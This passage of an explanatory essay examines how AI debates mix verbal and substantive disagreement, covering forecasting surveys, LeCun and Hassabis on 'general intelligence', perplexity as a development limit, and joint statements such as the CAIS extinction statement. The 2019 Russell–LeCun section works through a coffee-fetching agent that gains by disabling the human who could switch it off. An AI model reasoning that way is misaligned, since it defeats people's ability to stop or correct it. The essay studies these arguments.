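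Differences between the definitions probably don't explain most of the gap, because some of them, including the treatment of physical work, would produce a gap in the opposite direction. But the 2023 survey is a reason for caution. Replacing "every task" with "every occupation" moved the ML authors' forecast 69 years later, from 2047 for high-level machine intelligence to 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The summit's definition closely resembles FAOL, and even repeats the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but the summit's date is 83 years before the ML authors' date for FAOL and only 14 years before their date for high-level machine intelligence.

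The closer match in wording therefore gives the larger gap. But the two questions still differ, because FAOL requires machines to be able to do every occupation, while the summit's question allows them to fail at almost 10% of roles, which could include all the hardest ones.

### How much harm counts

LEAP also shows that the answer to "is AI dangerous?" depends on the size of the disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%.

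The experts gave much lower odds of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The same panel can therefore support both the claim that AI will probably cause a major disaster and the claim that it probably won't cause a global catastrophe. A reader who hears only that experts consider AI "a serious risk" can't tell which of these they mean.

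Some ambiguity remained even though the question specified a death toll. Experts also forecast catastrophes from any cause, and the institute calculated what share of the total risk each person attributed to AI. Those who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If a government used AI to plan a war that killed a billion people, two forecasters could agree on every event and still disagree about whether AI had caused the catastrophe.

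### When is AI a "normal technology"?

Writers can also fix terms in a written debate, as two groups did in late 2025. Both had published their views that April. *AI 2027*, a scenario, predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, possibly through superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual economic improvement like that which followed electricity and the internet. From the titles alone, the two sides seem to disagree about whether AI is "normal".

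In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which begins with the point that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI". Adding "before strong AGI" has much the same effect as the method of elimination, because it removes the apparent conflict over "normal" and leaves a question about when strong AGI will arrive and what it will do. A machine-written abstract of the essay lists further points of agreement: alignment remains unsolved, AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and developers should be open about their work and accept independent audits.

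The remaining disagreement is large. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side calls its biggest difference with Kapoor and Narayanan "paradigmatic". It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting models to overcome the limits that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Someone who expects strong AGI in a few years can agree that AI will be normal until then, but will find that much less reassuring than someone who expects decades of normality.

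The two sides had a good reason to look for agreement and chose which points to include, so the length of their list doesn't measure how much of the dispute was about words. The list does show that they could agree on quite specific policies while still disagreeing about whether AI will soon transform the world.

### Forecasts that events have settled

A precise forecast has a big advantage over an argument about definitions because events can prove it wrong. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups had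 underestimated the pace of progress, which people could see without agreeing on what "intelligence" meant.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models also did much better than forecasters had expected on three standard tests: MATH, which uses competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. Domain experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Across these tests and the Olympiad, the experts' average probability was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

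In a newer survey, run in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

These results settle the specific questions they tested, but not the dispute over existential risk. A skeptic can admit to having been wrong about the Olympiad and still think that an AI able to win a gold medal would have no reason to kill people. The institute also found that the correlations between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts in the tournament and their estimates of long-term risks were close to zero. The experts were more accurate on AI progress, but the two groups were about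 equally accurate across all the resolved questions, partly because the experts had been more overoptimistic about climate technology.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. His answer will determine whose forecast was better, but people who fully agree on what the machines can do may still disagree about whether he was right to call them AGI.

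## Public exchanges in which the parties talked past each other

When scientists argue on a podcast or a social network, nobody sets definitions they all have to accept, as the organisers of a forecasting tournament do. Readers can still apply the method of elimination by restating the scientists' claims without the contested word.

Four exchanges between 2019 and 2026 are documented well enough to restate each side's position. They can't show how often disputes about AI are about words, because people tend to remember and preserve arguments in which famous scientists flatly contradict each other, and those may be unusually confused or heated. LeCun is a main party to two of the four. The people involved never approved the restatements, so a restatement that removes a conflict may have left out something one of them cared about.

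### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary".

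Both men used chess as an example. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search the possible moves. Hassabis found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, but granted that even Magnus Carlsen has limited time and memory. So they agree about how well people play chess, and LeCun presumably doesn't deny that people invented it.

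If the word "general" is set aside, Hassabis's claim is about what a brain could learn in principle. He wrote that, given enough time, memory and data, the architecture of such a system could learn anything computable, as a Turing machine (an idealised computer from mathematical theory) could. LeCun's claim is about what people can do with the time and memory they have. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and mentioned the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others across all possible problems. A person can consistently believe both that brains could learn anything with unlimited resources and that they are good at only some things in practice.

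LeCun was therefore right about most of the exchange. But Hassabis also described AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, as approximate Turing machines, like the brain. That is little evidence of what they will do soon, because a system that can learn anything in unlimited time might need a million years to learn to load a dishwasher. The substantive disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about how much today's methods can achieve in practice.

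Hassabis and LeCun still disagreed about this at Davos in January 2026, although they were closer than their quarrel on X suggested. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that neither thought current language models would be enough. Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", and that AI still needed to learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. LeCun said language models would never reach human-level intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build "world models" that learn from video and predict what will happen to objects, rather than predicting every pixel.

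The term "language model" could start another verbal dispute here. If one of Hassabis's breakthroughs turned out to be a component that predicts the physical consequences of actions, LeCun could say the result was no longer a language model, and Hassabis could call it an improved one. To avoid this, someone could ask them whether a system trained mainly to predict tokens (small pieces of text or other data) would ever understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. LeCun thinks it wouldn't. Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in an earlier debate with LeCun that complex abilities can emerge from simple next-token prediction at a very large scale. That disagreement is substantive, and engineers can test it by building the systems.

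It's harder to tell how far apart LeCun and Hassabis are on timing, because neither The Decoder nor Kahn gives a date from LeCun. LeCun called talk of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Hassabis doesn't expect it that soon either, and put it five to ten years away. Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in the same month as LeCun's podcast that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. That sounds like the kind of forecast LeCun was attacking, but Legg meant agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, a much lower standard than Hassabis uses.

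LeCun's comment about delusion is also hard to square with his claim that the concept of AGI makes no sense, because a forecast of AGI couldn't be wrong if the term meant nothing. He evidently took the forecasters to mean human-level AI and thought they were wrong about when it would arrive. He objects to "AGI" as a misleading name for something he is willing to make predictions about.

### Whether AGI already exists

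Hassabis told an audience at Davos that AI was "nowhere near" AGI. Altman had said elsewhere that we were already beginning to slip past AGI toward superintelligence. Both men run companies that build leading models, so it seems unlikely that either was that badly mistaken about what the models could do.

The term AGI had caused trouble for years. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay in *Science*, Mitchell (2024) warned readers not to assume from all the talk about AGI that people agreed on what it meant, since the AI community was still debating whether the term "means anything coherent at all".

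Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so a system that lacks even one of them doesn't qualify. Kahn doesn't report which definition Altman used, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard without ever having an original scientific idea.

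Suppose there were exactly 100 human cognitive abilities and an AI system had 80 of them. Someone who defines AGI as having most of the abilities would say that it exists, and someone who defines it as having all of them would say that it doesn't. Neither would have to change their answer if the system improved from 80 abilities to 99, so they could agree about every advance and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

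Both sides can accept many of the same facts about what AI can do. In January 2026 Hassabis said that AI had begun to tackle previously unproved conjectures. LeCun said that it could pass the bar exam and write code, but that nobody had a domestic robot or a car that could drive itself anywhere. Altman could agree with all of this and still say that AGI had arrived, if he wasn't counting physical work. More recent progress doesn't settle the matter either. Hassabis's definition required AI to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he called "much harder" than tackling other people's, so even a long run of proofs wouldn't meet it.

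The dispute is about more than where to set the threshold. Mitchell argued that many AI practitioners view intelligence very differently from scientists who study human and animal minds, and that this affects what they predict. For example, Hassabis listed continual learning among the missing abilities. A system without it could still do most jobs well if it is just a useful extra, but if people depend on it whenever their work changes, the system would keep failing in ways that its test scores didn't predict. Two people who agree on those scores could therefore expect quite different results when a company puts the system to work.

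At Davos, Amodei made two predictions that don't depend on the word "AGI". He said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in multiple fields within two. "Nobel-level" is a bit vague, but the claim about developers is clear enough for Hassabis and LeCun to put a probability on it, and its deadline is January 2027. Their probabilities would show more about where they disagree with Amodei than another argument about whether AGI exists.

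### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short article in Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover by confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others joined a long argument in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves that exchange.

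Russell made his main point with a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. In his example, the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 10% chance of stopping the agent before it delivers. The agent can expect 0.9 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so the best plan is to press, which is instrumental convergence in its simplest form. The same holds for any chance of being stopped above zero.

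Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they would retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 30% chance that other people would stop the agent, the agent's expected score would be only 0.7 points, and it should not press the button. LeCun objected that designers would include a safeguard. If the objective subtracted 5 points for harming a human, pressing the button would leave the agent with −4. All the arithmetic is correct, but each man was describing a different situation. Russell compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the sum would be different if one of the numbers were 3.

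Some of the argument arose because the two sides used three words differently, including "drive". LeCun and Zador meant a desire that someone has built into the machine, as evolution built hunger into animals. Russell was talking about anything the best plan requires. LeCun accepted that a robot fetching coffee could have self-preservation as a sub-goal, but said that the sub-goal would disappear once the coffee arrived, and that people could then turn the robot off.

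They also disagreed about what counts as dominating people. Zador argued against expecting killer robots on the grounds that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. But a robot that nobody can switch off was one of the things Russell was trying to prevent, whether or not it hurt anyone.

The word "goal" caused the most misunderstanding. Russell used it to mean a fixed objective that people write down in advance, with the machine giving no weight to anything they forget to include. LeCun and the AI researcher Francesca Rossi assumed that a goal would come with safeguards and priorities, and LeCun expected people to revise it when problems appeared. Russell had told Vanity Fair that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" would have a reason to protect itself, which is much less plausible if the goal can be "fetch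 the coffee, but stop when anyone asks".

Part of the dispute goes away when it is restated without those words. Both sides could accept that a machine built only to maximise some fixed quantity might disable the people who could stop it, if this were easy enough, and that nobody should build one. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. Near the end of the thread, he listed what he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict every consequence of fixed incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective. Russell also wanted to abandon fixed objectives. He favoured machines that are uncertain about what people want and avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear.

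The remaining disagreement, as LeCun described it, was over how likely people were to accidentally build a machine that threatened humanity's existence because its objective was badly designed and nobody could change it. The answer depends on whether people would notice a harmful objective and correct it in time, not on what anyone means by "goal".

LeCun and Russell both used Facebook as an example and agreed about what it had done, but they focused on different parts of the story. LeCun was impressed that the company had corrected its mistake. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and more recently had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, after bad side effects emerged. Russell replied that this proved his point, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users.

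Russell also used climate change to answer LeCun's claim that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Nobody had designed fossil fuel companies to threaten humanity, he said, and society had known about the harm for decades without managing to correct it. LeCun could reply that machines are easier to fix than companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Bengio gave the best reason to think that past corrections might be a poor guide to future ones. He argued that as agents become more powerful, they can more easily exploit a badly written objective and each mistake does more damage, so people have less warning and less time to react.

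LeCun proposed that equally powerful AI systems could help set the objectives. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a network that learns to judge another network's output. Bengio replied that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge doesn't work. Researchers can make progress on this technical disagreement without first agreeing on what "alignment" means.

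Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If so, the three could agree about the odds and disagree only about how much risk is acceptable, and the method of elimination can't resolve that disagreement. But LeCun never adopted that figure, and he and Russell seem to have disagreed about the odds as well.

Some of the evidence that the thread lacked now exists. LeCun complained in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had a design for one, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies now train autonomous agents in large numbers. According to the Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments for training models by reward and penalty, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. So designers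 can train a system on the wrong objective without being "unbelievably stupid", contrary to what LeCun suggested. But the company did trace the problem to its source, as he would have expected. These cases can't settle the original question, which was about systems so powerful that a late correction would be useless.

### Whether better prediction means more intelligence

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared way to compare AI models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If p stands for that probability, then:

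**loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and perplexity = e^loss**

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A lower perplexity is better. Developers calculate it after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman recommended perplexity in their proposal to limit "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin reported that the company considers perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

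Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

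*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for four of OpenAI's older models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
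| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most intelligent of the four models by loss, and o3 is the most intelligent by test scores. These claims don't conflict once the word "intelligent" is removed. The raw model behind GPT-4.5 predicts text better, and the finished o3 performs better on the tests. Pachocki wrote that developers' other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor, so he uses the word for what the raw model has. Kaplan was more interested in what the finished system can do, and argued that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

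Pachocki and Kaplan agree about more than their wording suggests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that Pachocki himself listed the neglect of later training as a weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of connection to practical tests of danger, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. Kaplan proposed keeping the measure and tracking three other things alongside it: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of the work of building new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

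A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, while a limit on capability scores would have stopped o3 first. The two limits could diverge much more over several years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published scores show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to improve much on GPT-4's perplexity, the limit might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time. It would then have blocked the models since GPT-5.3, because pretraining has been improving quickly again.

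When OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing to a model's IQ and Kaplan objects, part of their argument is a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how a word should be used. They accept the same figures but disagree about which figures should count as measuring how smart a model is when deciding who has to stop.

The rest of the disagreement is about what would happen under a limit on pretraining, and it would remain if everyone stopped using the word "intelligence". Kaplan predicted that such a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make systems depart from what people intend. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who write for the AI Futures Project, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems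 without breaking the limit. They support Pachocki's proposal anyway, because they think it would still slow development and companies could add other limits later.

The phrase "relative to people" is a bigger problem for OpenAI's proposal. Perplexity ranks models against one another, but a score doesn't show which human abilities a model has matched. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Two companies could therefore appear to agree by accepting the same limit, while one expected it to allow a competent assistant and the other expected it to allow a machine that outperforms every scientist. At present, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't write down the same number, because they measure loss on different data and in different units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by making a shared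 dataset.

A shared dataset wouldn't stop companies from cheating, which was another of Kaplan's concerns. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to every token containing it, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick. It's less clear whether a company is "gaming" the measure if it changes how it divides text into tokens, or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. Either could be ordinary research, and an auditor would have to decide whether it counted as gaming before the company could continue training.

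## Joint statements signed for different reasons

LeCun and Hassabis knew that they disagreed, even though much of their quarrel was about a word. People who sign the same statement have less reason to check what the others mean by it. Four public statements about AI, issued between March 2023 and November 2026, drew signatures from people with very different views. Some signatories may have seemed to agree only because they understood the words differently, but others understood the words and signed without believing them.

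### A pause that few signatories expected

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators couldn't understand or reliably control. More than 50,000 people signed within two months.

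Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed the letter. The two MIT students emailed 143 people, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Many liked the idea of a pause, but almost none had signed with much hope of getting one, and some thought a pause was the wrong step. A large majority didn't share the apocalyptic worries expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

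They signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Their worries also differed. Vardi expected more convincing phishing emails, Winfield was angry about how technology companies treat content moderators, and the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola worried most about weapons. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, feared extinction.

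Vardi knew what the letter meant and rejected most of it, so his signature isn't an example of false agreement. It could still mislead readers who assume that everyone on the list wanted a six-month pause because AI might escape human control. The interviews can't show how many of the 50,000 did want that, because the sample was small and came from the earliest signatories, and most of the people contacted didn't reply. The interviews also took place about a month after publication, when criticism of the letter may have encouraged people to distance themselves from it.

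Some of that criticism came from researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that they thought the letter paid too much attention to speculative risks. Vardi had a similar objection, telling Struckman and Kupiec that "now we must deal with the clear and present danger". So Vardi was on the opposite side of the letter from critics with similar worries, and on the same side as Koppel, whose worries were very different.

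### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A statement that short gave signatories like Vardi far less to disagree with.

One person could sign the statement because they worried about a machine that resists shutdown, and another because they worried about a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The signatories didn't have to give a probability or a date, or choose between more research funding and a ban.

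People can agree with the CAIS statement while holding very different estimates of extinction risk. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, cite estimates from prominent people who discuss AI extinction risk, ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky. Both estimates are compatible with the statement, because even a 2% chance of extinction would be a good reason to make something a global priority. The two estimates are at least 6.1 apart in log-odds. The median estimates of the skeptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project were only 5.3 apart, even though the organisers had chosen these participants because they disagreed. Comparing two individuals with two group medians exaggerates the contrast.

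Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also asked 2,407 American adults about the statement in early June 2023 and adjusted the results to match the US population. They estimated that 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% said there was no chance.

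About 68% of adults worried at most "a little bit" in daily life about AI's negative effects, so at least 27% must have agreed with the statement while hardly worrying about AI. The two answers are consistent, since people can want governments to prevent nuclear war without thinking about it every day. Agreement with the statement is therefore poor evidence of alarm.

The probabilities are no more reliable than those in the survey experiments. An earlier Rethink Priorities poll offered answers in words, and about 66% of adults chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI. That is hard to reconcile with a median of 15% unless the answer format made a big difference.

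Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why people rejected the statement. The most common reason, mentioned by 36% of them (about 9% of all adults), was that other priorities mattered more. Many in this group named climate change.

Part of this disagreement could be about words. The sentence's wording is "a global priority", not the top one, and "such as" leaves room for climate change on the list. Two people who both rank climate change first and AI fifth could answer differently if one read "a global priority" as "the most important problem" and the other as "one of several". Elsey and Moss warn that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies to carry it out, and that people who reject the comparison with pandemics may still support some of those policies.

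### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was more specific about what to do. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was both broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. Bloomberg listed Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the signatories.

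A signatory writing in Asia Times described the statement as an "unequivocal call for a global ban", in contrast to the temporary pause requested in the 2023 letter. But the statement sets conditions for ending the ban, so people can sign it as a delay of, say, five years or as a permanent ban, depending on how soon, if ever, they think researchers could solve the control problem.

The conditions are also hard to apply. Suppose every expert agreed that a proposed superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone. There would be a scientific consensus on the risk, but not on whether the project was safe. Koppel had told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1% chance was too high, while others might accept it in return for cures for cancer. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a referendum or a favourable opinion poll, in one country or in every country.

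The word "superintelligence" is also hard to apply. The preamble's definition covers "essentially all" cognitive tasks, so a system that outperformed every scientist but was bad at office politics might not qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents the ban as compatible with AI tools that help solve major problems. Someone would have to decide when a scientific tool had become the superintelligence that the signatories wanted to prohibit.

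### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI despite warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

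The signatories included Nate Soares and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, a movement of "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible, also signed. So did Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the philosophical movements that inspired much AI safety work. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, acknowledged that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*.

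Hendrycks said they were united by alarm at any company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good". That is mainly an objection to power. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also calls the attempt to build self-improving AI reckless.

Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, applies a different standard. He isn't sure whether it's moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that competitors would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to "change the circumstances". A company could have the best safeguards in the industry and still fail to meet this standard if it did too little to end the race.

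It is harder to tell why most of the signatories signed, because the statement lists their names and job titles but not their reasons. Verdon presumably doesn't object to building AI quickly, so the charge about amassing power may have mattered more to him, but that is a guess.

The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a charge that readers could endorse whether they think the company wanted too much regulation or too little. An opponent of AI regulation could take the phrase to mean rules that burden smaller competitors. But Constantin reports that when the Center for AI Safety set out its own charges, it accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

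Other critics use "safe" in still other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, had argued in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still not good enough. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Neither is listed as a signatory on the statement's website.

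Without the word "safe", the accusation could be any of these:

- Anthropic takes fewer precautions than its competitors.
- Anthropic's precautions won't be good enough for the systems it plans to build.
- Anthropic is acquiring more power than any company should have.
- Anthropic's current products harm people.

Someone can accept the second and reject the first, which is roughly the position Mowshowitz described. An employee may call Anthropic safe because it is more careful than its rivals, while a critic calls it unsafe because no company is careful enough, and the two may agree about everything Anthropic has done. They would still have a reason to argue over the word "safe". Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public, and the signatories accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors.

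### The case for signing anyway

Signatories can defend signing the same statement for different reasons as ordinary politics. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman told Struckman and Kupiec. He had signed because he agreed with the overall sentiment. Koppel thought the 2023 letter was meant to get "as many people on board as possible with some common ground". Joe Kwon, whose priorities were very different from Koppel's, would have been happy if it drew attention to the risks even without a moratorium. The letter did draw attention to them, although the laboratories didn't pause.

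People can also want the same policy for different reasons. Bristow and colleagues argue that researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with AI escaping control disagree about how likely that is, and often about moral priorities. Yet both groups support many of the same proposals and think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. A law requiring outside audits could help with both biased hiring software and the risk of an AI takeover, so people worried about either could support it without agreeing on which danger is greater.

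This defence justifies using a joint statement as a call to action, but not treating its signatures as a survey of what experts believe. Hendrycks was open about the coalition's disagreements, which makes that mistake less likely. But someone who sees only a headline about Nobel laureates and accelerationists calling a company unsafe could easily assume they fear the same thing.

### When a law has to define its terms

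The differences return when people have to choose a particular rule. None of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about what to do instead.

| Signatory | Worries included | Preferred approach |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Perilli, technology executive | Job losses, and a narrow group of developers influencing the whole world | Let companies continue, but make their data and training methods open to scrutiny |
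| Benjamin Rosman, computer scientist | Fraud and misinformation | Oversight committees, and less public access to very large models |
| Andrew Barto, pioneer of reinforcement learning | Propaganda, and systems that pursue badly specified objectives | Strong regulation of industry that doesn't inhibit research |
| James Koppel, software trainer | Extinction | Don't develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 |

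A law that limited public access while letting laboratories keep training larger models might satisfy Rosman, but it would barely address Koppel's main worry. A ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would satisfy Koppel, but Perilli didn't want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing".

Two people who both say they want "AI safety legislation" can discover when they see a draft bill that they want different laws. Anthropic ran into this problem in October 2026, after someone leaked its draft of a federal AI safety bill. Amodei had already written an essay in favour of pacing AI development. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft left out some ideas because they were so new. Anthropic was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand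 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz wasn't sure the draft was better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

Legislators can put off the argument by writing a vague term into the law and letting a panel interpret it, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with "AGI". The length of a ban that lasted until there was "broad scientific consensus" would then depend on who sat on the panel. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project might want superforecasters on it, while the concerned group might want alignment researchers, and those two panels might lift the ban decades apart.

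The signers' disagreements can also return when no law is involved. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay twelve days after the statement against the company appeared. Someone who signed because they thought Anthropic was moving too fast could see the delay as a small improvement. An accelerationist who signed because they thought Anthropic was becoming too powerful would have no reason to welcome slower progress, and might suspect the company of trying to slow its competitors too.

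## How the meaning of "alignment" changed as it entered machine learning conferences

"Alignment" has been used as the name of a problem in AI only since 2014. Most of the people who adopted the term wrote down what they meant by it, so readers can follow how its meaning changed almost year by year. By 2022, developers were using it to mean training chatbots to give answers that people like. When a company reports that its alignment work is going well and a critic replies that alignment is unsolved, they may be talking about different problems.

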